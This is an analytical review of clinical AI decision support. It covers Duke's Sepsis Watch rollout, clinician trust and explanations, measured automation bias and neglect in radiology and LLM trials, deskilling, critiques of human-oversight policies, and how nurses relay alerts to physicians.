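Other measures would have built trust just as well if the model had been poor. In the four weeks before the launch, the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between the nurses and the emergency department. Clinicians who had been involved in the design promoted Sepsis Watch to their colleagues as a home-grown solution, while the lead developers had little contact with frontline staff. The team never used "artificial intelligence" in its communications or presentations. This was not necessarily dishonest, and a new tool needs some goodwill before anyone can learn from using it. But Sendak and colleagues report that clinicians may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot and adjusted their view over time. The campaign may have caused that excess trust,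 which experience then corrected.

Nurses and physicians also came to trust the model to different degrees. The nurses Sandhu interviewed spoke highly of its accuracy, while the physicians complained about missed cases and false alarms. Three of the eight nurses had helped develop the system, compared with one of the seven physicians. The nurses also received data on the programme's success and took pride in their new role, while the physicians dealt with the interruptions. Involvement in the project may therefore explain some of the difference. Some physicians who doubted an alert still watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner, so they relied on the tool to some extent without trusting it.

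### The case against requiring explanations

A US government research plan stated that "truly trustworthy AI requires explainable AI". Sendak and colleagues disagree. They point out that doctors already rely on laboratory tests without knowing exactly how the equipment works. Doctors also treat illnesses whose causes they don't fully understand, and a team member's remark about this gave the paper its title. For sepsis, it is hard to say what a good explanation would look like, because experts dispute the definition and don't fully understand how the condition develops.

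Sendak and colleagues also argue that an explanation wouldn't be enough. Many clinicians lack the technical training to check one, researchers disagree about what counts as an explanation, and even a good one doesn't make anyone accountable for the tool.

"The Human Body Is a Black Box," a paper on Duke's sepsis model, argues that clinical decisions need explaining even when the model cannot be inspected. A physician who starts treatment has to be able to justify it from the patient's condition. Duke's nurses began reading the patient's chart before they phoned the physician, so that they could discuss more than the model's risk score.

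One hospital is enough to show that explanations aren't always necessary, provided that its clinicians really did trust the tool. The evidence that they did comes from 27 interviews and just over 30 hours of observation. An independently funded anthropologist collected it, which gives some protection against the builders' optimism. The evidence that nurses came to value the unexplained model is good, but the evidence for physicians is weaker. Because Duke didn't try explanations, the case can't show whether they would have increased trust or improved decisions, and it doesn't test the claim that explanations are insufficient.

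The comparison with laboratory tests has a weakness that Sendak and colleagues partly acknowledge. Regulators make sure that laboratory tests are reliable, but rules for machine learning in healthcare were still at an early stage. Duke's team had worked with regulatory officials to ensure that Sepsis Watch counted as decision support and not as a diagnostic device. (Under the FDA's 2026 guidance, a tool that predicts sepsis within hours and gives no reasons would probably count as a device.) The safety board, the committee and the local tests had to take the regulator's place, and Duke decided for itself how strict they would be. A hospital also cannot check a sepsis model the way a laboratory calibrates its machines, because experts disagree about who has sepsis. The analogy therefore supports trusting an unexplained tool that somebody independent has checked, but not trusting one simply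 because doctors are used to not knowing how things work.

To judge how much weight an alert deserves, a doctor needs to know what information goes into the model, but doesn't need to understand its calculations. One physician in Sandhu's study said that whenever they ordered blood cultures, a call from Sepsis Watch seemed to follow an hour later. This is plausible because the model's inputs, like the original Epic model's, included actions doctors take when they already suspect an infection, such as giving antibiotics. According to Sendak, including these actions improved the model's performance. But an alert based on them partly repeats the doctor's own suspicion, so it deserves less weight as a second opinion.

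### What clinicians elsewhere wanted to know

Users of another sepsis system had similar views to Duke's nurses. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 13 physicians and 7 nurses at a 285-bed community hospital that used the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). None of them fully understood the machine learning, and some wrongly believed the system just checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits. They didn't think knowing the logic behind an individual alert would change their decisions. They had come to trust TREWS by watching how it behaved with different patients, hearing colleagues recommend it and learning how researchers had validated it.

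However, TREWS partly explained its alerts. It listed the measurements the model used and starred the most important ones for each alert, although clinicians had little time to explore these features. It also held back an alert until the patient showed signs of organ dysfunction, so that clinicians could check the warning themselves. At Duke, clinicians often felt uncomfortable when the model flagged a patient who had no clear symptoms, and some physicians wanted to know why. Being able to confirm an alert at the bedside may provide much of what people hope to get from an explanation, but waiting for visible signs delays the alert.

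This study has some of the same limitations as the one at Duke. Henry had helped develop the system, and everyone interviewed had used it for at least six months. Clinicians who disliked it may have been less willing to take part.

A survey at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta seems to contradict these findings. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports responses from 57 clinicians, mostly from intensive care units and emergency departments. All of them rated transparency as important or very important, and 79% agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases their trust. But 35 of them had never used AI in their clinical work, and the study relied on hypothetical situations and mock alerts. It's easy to call transparency important in a survey, but reading an explanation during a shift takes time, which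 the TREWS users said they didn't have.

The Emory clinicians also had a broad idea of what counts as an explanation. In interviews, 11 of them compared versions of an alert that recommended changing a patient's intravenous fluid. Seven preferred a fuller explanation with a link to the supporting study over a short recommendation. The link would help them judge whether the treatment works, but it wouldn't show how the model had selected the patient.

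This suggests that the studies disagree less than they seem to. Many clinicians want to know where a tool came from, what evidence supports it and when it is likely to fail. One doctor who used TREWS wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study resembled their own. Questions about a particular alert seem to become more urgent when it conflicts with what the clinician can see. A hospital can answer the general questions once, during training or on something like the Model Facts sheet, but it can only answer questions about a particular alert when that alert appears.

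Support for local testing is particularly strong in Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026), *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*. They interviewed 22 professionals, some of whom were thinking about future tools rather than ones they had used. A senior cardiologist wanted proof that a tool was safe "in our patients and in our hospital". An infectious disease specialist worried that a model trained on American prescribing data would recommend the wrong antibiotics, because resistance patterns in Jordan are different. A pharmacist said that patients often don't mention the herbal remedies they take. Explaining a model's calculations wouldn't reveal a remedy missing from the patient's record, but a local trial might show that the tool's advice was causing problems. At Emory, clinicians worried about inaccurate vital signs in the records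 and about patient groups with little data. These are also reasons to test a tool locally, though the clinicians didn't put it that way.

Clinicians in all four places also gave weight to what colleagues or their institution thought. Duke had its clinical champions, and many TREWS users started using the system because a colleague or head of department endorsed it. The clinicians interviewed at Emory favoured training from "super users", colleagues who know a new system well and can help others with it. A senior nurse in Jordan said, "I cannot independently evaluate an algorithm," but would trust a tool if the hospital had verified it.

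The nurse's position is reasonable. But endorsement is useful only if somebody has examined the evidence. If the nurse trusts the hospital and the hospital trusts an enthusiastic head of department, a bad tool can gain everyone's confidence. Clinical leaders at Duke had reviewed the model's alerts before the launch, so their support was based on evidence. They also had an interest in the project's success. Several members of the team are named as inventors of the model, which Duke licensed to a company called Cohere Med in July 2019, although they hold no shares in the company.

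Duke's decision to avoid the term "artificial intelligence" might have been popular at Emory, where 8 of the 11 interviewees preferred an alert that didn't mention AI. The versions differed in other ways too, so the wording may not have been the reason, but one physician there said people were getting "burnt out by the term". However, the label can also warn clinicians to watch for mistakes that AI makes while appearing certain. In Jordan, 17 of the 22 interviewees were concerned about such mistakes, which a junior doctor might hesitate to question.

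### The missing evaluation

The registered evaluation was meant to show whether Duke's clinicians were right to trust Sepsis Watch. The team planned to compare patients treated before the launch with those treated after it. The main outcome was completion of the treatment bundle, and other outcomes included deaths in hospital and length of stay. It also planned to check for overtreatment. The team decided against a randomised trial, partly because the nurses it had trained might have applied what they learned to patients in the comparison group.

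The study ended in July 2019, according to BiotechHunter's copy of the registry entry, *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy lists 32,003 participants in a single group but no results. Duke does not appear to have published the full evaluation. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed the system, says on its website that the evaluation of clinical outcomes is "underway".

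Health Data Management's *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis* reports preliminary figures from a conference talk by Will Ratliff, a programme manager at the institute. Ratliff said that staff completed the bundle for an average of 28% of patients between 2016 and the third quarter of 2018, and for 63% in the next two quarters.

This is a large increase, but the earlier period covers almost three years, and performance may already have been improving before the launch. Sendak reports 51% for completing three of the steps within three hours from March to August 2018. This measure is different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the size of the improvement could depend heavily on the baseline. It is also unclear how much the model contributed, because a nurse who phones to check that a patient has received antibiotics might improve the figures even with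 a much simpler model.

Completing the CMS sepsis bundle may not save lives either. CIDRAP's *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle* describes a systematic review that found no evidence linking completion to lower mortality.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports patient outcomes for a different deep-learning model, in two emergency departments before and after they began using it. Bundle completion rose by 5.0 percentage points, and in-hospital sepsis mortality fell by 1.9 points, though this design can't rule out other causes. The researchers believed their study was the first to link live use of a deep-learning model to better outcomes for patients with sepsis, so they evidently knew of no such result from Duke.

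*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested Duke's model on emergency patients at another health system, Summa Health. That kind of study can show whether the model predicts sepsis elsewhere, but not whether Duke's patients benefited. The nurses at Duke had some grounds for believing that Sepsis Watch helped staff complete treatment on time. The institute had also estimated, from an analysis before the launch, that the early warnings could save eight lives a month. The registered evaluation included deaths in hospital, so its results could help show whether that estimate was realistic.

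## When professionals follow the advice and when they override it

Clinicians who have good reason to trust a tool still have to decide in each case whether to follow its advice. Researchers can measure how often they adopt wrong advice (*over-reliance*) and how often they reject correct advice (*under-reliance*).

Suppose a radiologist and an AI tool separately judge the same 100 scans as normal or abnormal. Both are right on 72 scans, only the AI is right on 18, only the radiologist is right on 8, and both are wrong on 2. The AI alone scores 90 and the radiologist alone scores 80. If the radiologist then sees the AI's answers and can change their own, only the 26 disagreements are at stake. Let p be the share of right advice the radiologist adopts in those disagreements, and q the share of wrong advice:

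Joint accuracy = 72 + 18p + 8(1 − q)

The under-reliance rate is 1 − p, and the over-reliance rate is q.

| How the radiologist uses the advice | p | q | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Always follows it | 1 | 1 | 90 |
| Follows it cautiously | 0.6 | 0.3 | 88.4 |
| Follows it readily | 0.9 | 0.5 | 92.2 |
| Never makes a mistake about it | 1 | 0 | 98 |

The cautious radiologist rejects most of the AI's wrong advice but does worse than the AI alone. The radiologist who follows advice readily accepts half of the wrong advice but still does better than the AI. Most of the AI's advice is right, so the harm from rejecting good advice can outweigh the benefit of catching errors. Training that only warns staff about automation bias could therefore make their decisions worse.

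The radiologist and the AI together beat the AI alone if more than half of the radiologist's overrides are right. The cautious radiologist makes 5.6 right overrides and 7.2 wrong ones, while the ready follower makes 4 right and 1.8 wrong.

### Experiments on automation bias

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on over-reliance among radiologists. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

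| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Sánchez cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the researchers simulated the tool. The radiologists also gave no ratings without the tool, so some might have made the same mistakes alone. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of radiology residents, has a similar problem because it counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, even if the resident would have given that answer anyway.

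In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings of these scans as unremarkable without AI and only 7 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. The groups were small, but the result suggests that experts can sometimes resist false alarms completely.

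Changing an answer to match the tool's isn't always automation bias. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some residents said they changed their mammogram ratings because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had missed, while others said they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, greater trust in the AI was the main reason. These changes in confidence should worry a hospital more, because a resident may feel surer without having looked at the image again.

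The amount of harm also depends on how often the tool is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. Twelve observations met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting wrong advice, which is 0.2% of all observations but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong. When a tool is rarely wrong, a pathologist who trusts it causes less harm but also gets less practice at catching errors.

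### Why good advice may not help

Professionals can also give good advice too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. They varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's estimated probability of disease and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have. The AI was a 2019 model with an AUROC of 0.85, more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. (The researchers defined the correct answer by averaging five chest specialists' opinions, so it has the weaknesses of any expert label.)

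When radiologists saw the AI's estimates, their own estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's estimates improved radiologists' accuracy when the AI was confident that a patient did not have a disease, and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source of information:

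Log-odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds before)

The odds are the probability that the patient has the disease divided by the probability that they don't. The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of how many times more likely its output is if the patient has the disease than if they don't. Someone who combined the information perfectly would have b = d = 1. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88.

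Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, and the AI's output is four times as likely with the disease as without it. If the AI's evidence is entirely new, the radiologist should raise the estimate to 50%. With the estimated weights, it rises to only about 30%. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting of the AI's evidence *automation neglect*, the opposite of automation bias.

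The researchers attribute the cases where the AI made radiologists worse to radiologists treating its evidence as independent of their own, although both had examined the same X-ray. Automation neglect can't explain these cases, because even a small move in the right direction is an improvement. For example, suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist estimates a 60% chance that one patient has it, while the AI estimates 30%. Because 30% is above 10%, the AI may seem to support the radiologist's suspicion. But an image that led the radiologist to a high estimate should have led the AI to one too, so its lower estimate may be a reason for doubt. In 22.5% of assessments, ignoring the overlap would have moved a radiologist in the wrong direction.

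This is harder to fix than too much or too little trust, because a radiologist would need to know which features the AI had already taken into account, and a probability on a screen doesn't show that.

### What the meta-analyses found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments in medicine and other fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

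On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

The researchers illustrate this with two tasks from the same experiment. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people alone were 55% accurate, and people using the AI were 69% accurate. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a professional's p and q depend partly on their own skill, and professionals will be least able to spot the AI's mistakes in the tasks where they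 most need its help.

Liu and colleagues combined 52 studies in health care. According to Qian's summary of their results in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2026), AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but the pair outperformed both the clinician and the AI alone less often than expected. Simultaneous review, in which clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment, worked better than a sequential hand-off. This isn't a decisive argument against forming an opinion first, because studies of the two arrangements may have differed in other ways. An independent first opinion also makes it possible to measure p and q, and mock jurors in the CT experiment were more lenient towards the radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result.

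Many studies can't show whether the clinician adds anything to the tool. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 67 of which compared clinicians' diagnoses with and without AI. Only 36 of those 67 also reported how the AI did alone. A hospital that reads only the other 31 may learn that its doctors should have the tool, but not whether their overrides improve on the tool's results.

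The pattern is the same with newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, examined 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in their earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain.

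*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) disputes the pessimistic reading of the first meta-analysis. Its reanalysis of the same 74 papers found that most of the experiments lacked design features that help people learn. The objection is serious because a radiologist who never finds out which of the AI's flags were right cannot learn when to follow them. But many hospitals don't give that feedback either, so the experiments may be a fair guide to current practice even if they underestimate what is possible.

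### Trials with language models

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured p and q directly in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 written questions. After each answer, they saw the response of a system called CORA, with passages from its sources, and could change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

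The physicians adopted CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 cases where only CORA was right (p = 0.64), and abandoned their own in 17 of the 48 cases where only they were right (q = 0.35). These counts imply that CORA alone would have been right 87.5% of the time. By sticking to their own judgement, the physicians kept 31 right answers but missed 61 from CORA. The trial had no group that reconsidered its answers without help, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering alone.

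In Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), *First, do NOHARM*, under-reliance was the more obvious problem. The researchers asked 101 US physicians to write treatment plans for patients whose doctors had consulted a specialist. Each physician wrote some plans with conventional resources, some with access to GPT-5.4 and some with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but some physicians didn't use it. Those who did averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it per case and often left out good recommendations it had made. Their plans scored below those of the leading models working alone. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and GPT-5.4's recommendations alone.

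Even following all of the advice would not have made the plans safe. Omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors across the AI systems that Wu and colleagues tested. A physician can reject a dangerous drug that appears in a list, but will notice that a necessary test is missing only if they have thought about the case independently.

Other trials had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes one from 2025 in which physicians with GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer, and did not automatically do better than GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial, physicians improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but again did not clearly beat the AI. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians using language models wrote better documentation, but factual error rates remained at about 26% to 36%.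 A reviewer who judges a note by its overall quality could easily miss those errors.

### Explanations can increase both kinds of agreement

An explanation improves decisions if it helps people tell right advice from wrong. It may instead make all advice more persuasive, so that people follow both right and wrong advice more often.

Chanda and colleagues found signs of this with citations. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% if they didn't. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, they abandoned their own answer in 15 of 23 cases if a source seemed to support CORA's, and in 2 of 25 otherwise. A passage about the right disease could seem to support a wrong answer, even though no source could have truly supported one.

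In the example of 100 scans, joint accuracy is 85.5% using the rates without apparent support and 88.6% using the rates with it. So persuasive sources can raise average accuracy even as physicians accept about eight times as much of the wrong advice. The comparison uses few cases, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the citations may not have caused the difference.

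Experiments with other kinds of explanation also call for caution. AI Consilium describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists deferred to the AI's diagnoses faster, whether right or wrong, when heatmaps showed which parts of an image had influenced it. In another study they cite, people trusted answers more when they came with citations, even if the researchers had chosen the citations at random.

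The evidence on explanations is mixed overall. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations in 2024, but in 2026 they found that AI helped people more when it gave an explanation. Strong and colleagues examined 53 studies of explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of these, 38 reported improvements, and 22 found that the format mattered, with some formats increasing mental effort or over-reliance. Some of this disagreement may come from what the studies measured. If a tool is usually right, an explanation that makes people agree with it more often will look like an improvement.

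The test for trust-building measures at Duke is also useful for explanations. Before a hospital relies on an explanation, it should show clinicians wrong advice with and without it, and check whether they reject the advice more often when the explanation is attached.

### Questioning the advice takes time

In another study, *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina observed radiologists in three departments of a US hospital using AI to assess breast cancer, lung cancer and the maturity of children's bones. In all three departments, the tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first judgement and came without reasons, which left the radiologists less certain.

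Only the lung cancer radiologists regularly took the AI's results into account in their final judgements. They had developed what the researchers call "interrogation practices", ways of relating the AI's result to their own knowledge. They looked at the image again and tried to work out what could have led the tool to its result. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this, and the AI's results did not become part of their decisions. All three departments could have told an inspector that a radiologist reviewed the AI's output, but this would not have shown whether the output affected decisions.

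Looking at a case again takes time. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists spent just under three minutes on each patient, and using the AI added only 4%, or about seven seconds. That may be enough when the radiologist and the AI agree, but it leaves little time to investigate a disagreement. Wang and colleagues found no overall time saving from language models in the three studies that measured it. If a hospital buys a tool to speed up its work and shortens appointments or reading times accordingly, professionals may not have enough time to discover that the advice is wrong.

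### Loss of skill

An override is useful only if the professional can be right when the tool is wrong. If the ready follower in the example can no longer judge four of the eight scans that only the radiologist gets right, the pair's score falls from 92.2 to 90.2, and almost all of its advantage over the AI alone disappears.

The most direct clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres that had introduced it to help find adenomas. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% in the three months after.

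The drop is worrying, but the study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could account for some of it. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill. Doctors may instead have become less attentive without the AI's prompts, which could be easier to reverse.

Trainees may never acquire the skill in the first place. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave Turkish secondary school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. On a later exam taken without it, students who had used an ordinary chat version did 17% worse than students who had never had access. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. School mathematics differs greatly from radiology, but the result suggests that a tool's design affects how much its users learn. Inexperienced readers were also the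 most easily misled in both the mammography and the aneurysm experiments, so hospitals have a reason to let trainees read some cases without AI.

If a tool is much better than any doctor, patients may gain more from it than they lose as doctors' skills fade from lack of practice. But staff sometimes have to manage without it. Even with as little downtime as Sepsis Watch had in its pilot at Duke, they would be without the tool for about 58 hours a year.

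### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that policymakers put too much faith in the people who review automated advice. Some of the policies forbid decisions without human involvement, while others require that officials have discretion to override the algorithm, or that their involvement be meaningful.

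Green first objects that people cannot do what these policies require. They accept bad advice, reject good advice and struggle to judge an algorithm's accuracy, and explanations don't reliably help. He also objects that the policies can do harm by making a flawed algorithm seem acceptable. An agency can point to the official who reviews each case and avoid asking whether it should use the algorithm at all. If something goes wrong, that official becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone the agency and the developer can blame.

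He proposes that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve the justification before the agency adopts the tool.

Human review often works in part. Chanda's physicians resisted 65% of the wrong advice in cases where they had first been right, and the very experienced aneurysm readers ignored the false alarms. But a safeguard that misses about a third of the errors it could have caught isn't enough for a tool that makes many of them. Green's demand for evidence also seems reasonable in medicine, where trials such as MASAI have shown that people and software can be tested together as a complete system.

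Another reply is that people in these systems do more than catch errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish several roles in *Humans in the Loop*, including providing someone to hold accountable and protecting the dignity of the people affected. A patient may want a doctor to explain a decision even if the doctor would never have changed it. This is a good reason to keep a professional involved, but it doesn't justify telling the patient that the professional is a check on the software's mistakes. An institution that wants professionals both to fill these other roles and to catch errors should test whether they do.

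Wu and colleagues argue that people won't be able to keep checking every recommendation as AI systems produce more of them, and they expect health systems to move towards auditing instead. Audits can reveal a pattern of errors that nobody would notice in a single case. But they usually come too late for the patient whose scan was misread, and somebody still needs the skill to recognise the error.

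### What a duty to override is worth

Suppose the tool in the example improves. The AI and the radiologist are now both right on 79 scans, only the AI is right on 18, only the radiologist on 1, and both are wrong on 2. The radiologist still gets 80 right alone, but the AI gets 97. Even a radiologist who never accepts wrong advice would have to accept more than 94% of the right advice for the pair to beat the AI. The rates in Chanda's trial were far below that. Telling radiologists to override the AI whenever they disagree with it would harm more patients than it protected.

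Agarwal and colleagues calculate from their experiment that, given how radiologists actually used the advice, it would be best to send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its estimate. If a missed diagnosis is harmful enough, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate. The calculation covers one finding at a time and uses a 2019 model, so the percentages may not apply to current tools. It also depends on radiologists continuing to make the same mistakes. If they learned to combine the AI's estimate with their own reading correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI. Sending cases to the AI alone also leaves no radiologist who can answer for those decisions.

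A duty to override makes more sense when the professional knows something the tool doesn't. A doctor may know that the scan belongs to a different patient, that a sensor has slipped, or that the patient takes a remedy missing from the record. The tool's average accuracy is then a poor guide to whether it is right this time. The chest X-ray experiment supports this kind of override, since the clinical history contained useful information the AI did not have.

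Some mistaken overrides can also do more harm than others, but joint accuracy weights every error equally. A radiologist who orders an unnecessary scan after the AI finds nothing may waste only some time and money, while wrongly dismissing a bleed that the AI flagged can be fatal. A hospital could therefore let staff add tests freely but require a second opinion before they dismiss a serious warning. It would have to record overrides and their outcomes to find out whether the rule worked.

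Some evidence supports asking another person. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups of several people and several AI systems gave the most reliable diagnoses, because people and AI tend to make different mistakes. The study combined separate diagnoses of written cases, whereas on a ward the second person may be junior to the first or may already have seen the AI's answer.

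## How a team passes on, interprets and challenges the output

In most of those experiments, one person saw the advice and made the decision. On a hospital ward, the person who sees an alert often has no authority to act on it, and whoever does may never see it. The patient's outcome then depends partly on what staff say to each other between the alert and the decision.

### From the screen to the patient

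Sendak and colleagues describe how a rapid response nurse at Duke monitored the Sepsis Watch app. The nurse could not diagnose or treat sepsis, and had to phone the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient, about everyone the app flagged. The nurse could not drop a doubtful alert without this call, because a patient moved to the "screened" or "treatment" list only after the two had spoken. The physician could examine the patient and decide on treatment, but never saw the app and knew its output only from the call. If the physician decided to treat, the nurse tracked the treatment in the app until it was complete.

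Physicians therefore still heard about the false alarms, which made up roughly four in five calls about high-risk patients. In the first weeks, few physicians seem to have known what the calls were for, and the department's medical and nursing directors had to promote the programme again.

Where nurses have no duty to call a physician about an alert, the alert may never reach one. In *System-Wide Evaluation of a Sepsis Bio-Surveillance Alert Application*, a doctoral nursing project, Shields examined a multistate group of community hospitals whose software sends sepsis alerts to nurses. If nurses pass on few of these alerts, they could be ignoring real cases or sensibly filtering out false ones. A hospital would have to follow up the patients whose alerts nurses didn't pass on to find out which.

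A physician's order doesn't guarantee treatment either. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* reports a trial with 1,377 patients at risk of not receiving every step of the three-hour sepsis bundle. The researchers randomly assigned 670 of them to the group with paging alerts. Clinicians placed the full set of orders for 198 of these patients (29.6%), compared with 21.1% of the control group. Only 152 (22.7%) received all of the care, compared with 17.1% of the control group, so at least 46 patients in the alert group had a full set of orders but did not receive all of the care. The difference between the groups was 8.5 percentage points for orders and 5.6 for care, and mortality was about the same in both.

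A nurse's response to an alert may also affect what the physician does next. Ayvaci, Mobini and Özer (2025) studied this with University Hospitals in Cleveland in *It Takes Two to Make It Right*. They treat nurses' responses to sepsis alerts as an influence on whether physicians comply with the treatment process. If so, a hospital that wants better compliance from physicians may need to start with how its nurses respond to alerts. The influence is hard to isolate because nurses and physicians both react faster to a patient who looks very ill.

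### Repair work on the telephone

Elish and Watkins studied the introduction of Sepsis Watch for a 2020 report by the research institute Data & Society. They argue that a new AI system breaks existing working relationships, and that people have to do *repair work* on those relationships before the technology can work as intended. At Duke, the rapid response nurses did most of this work.

The phone calls upset the usual hierarchy because a nurse was now prompting a senior physician to consider a diagnosis. The nurses also hadn't seen the patients and came from another unit, cardiac intensive care, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch*. Royer's (2020) summary of the study, *Repairing Innovation*, describes early tension. Emergency physicians complained that the system hindered their professional discretion, and they did not see sepsis as a priority for their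 department, although hospital managers did. Yet in *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018), an emergency doctor interviewed before the launch said sepsis was "always on the front burner". Some of the later complaints may therefore have been more about the calls than about sepsis.

The nurses had to find ways to present a score so that the physician would follow up and not be annoyed. Elish and Watkins call this *emotional labour*, the effort of managing one's own and other people's feelings as part of a job.

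The nurses also made a habit of reading the patient's chart before they phoned, which the design team had not planned. Sendak and colleagues report that the nurses did this to prepare for questions from physicians, and one interviewee called it "due diligence". Over time the nurses became skilled at assessing sepsis from a distance, although nurses traditionally assess patients in person.

Duke allowed some time for these habits to develop. Staff from the innovation team first trained a small group of nurses, one to one, during their shifts. After a month, the nurses' feedback led to a few changes in the workflow, and a new version of the app followed a month later. A hospital that copied only the software and the original protocol would adopt the phone call but not the habit of reading the chart.

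Elish and Watkins say that work like this is often hidden and undervalued, because people who admire AI tend to admire those who invent it. Duke did recognise part of the effort. It created a full-time post for working with front-line staff, and Sendak and colleagues call the nurses integral to the system. But a manager who had used the planned workflow to decide how many nurses to employ would have allowed no time for reading charts. (Elish is also one of the authors of the paper by Sendak and colleagues, so the two accounts aren't independent.)

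Elish and Watkins also wonder whether the calls improved care more than the scores did, by keeping sepsis in physicians' minds. A hospital could test this by having nurses make the same calls about patients chosen by a much simpler rule.

### Knowing what the others know

Two ideas from research on teams help explain what the calls achieved. A *shared mental model* is a common understanding of the situation, the goal and each member's role, which lets people predict what will happen and what their colleagues will do. *Transactive memory* is a team's knowledge of who knows what, so members can ask the right colleague and nobody has to hold all the information.

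Suppose a physician hears "high risk" and concludes that the patient probably has sepsis, while the nurse on the phone knows that only about one in five patients labelled this way has it. Because their mental models differ, the physician may treat too readily at first and then, after several false alarms, stop listening to the nurse.

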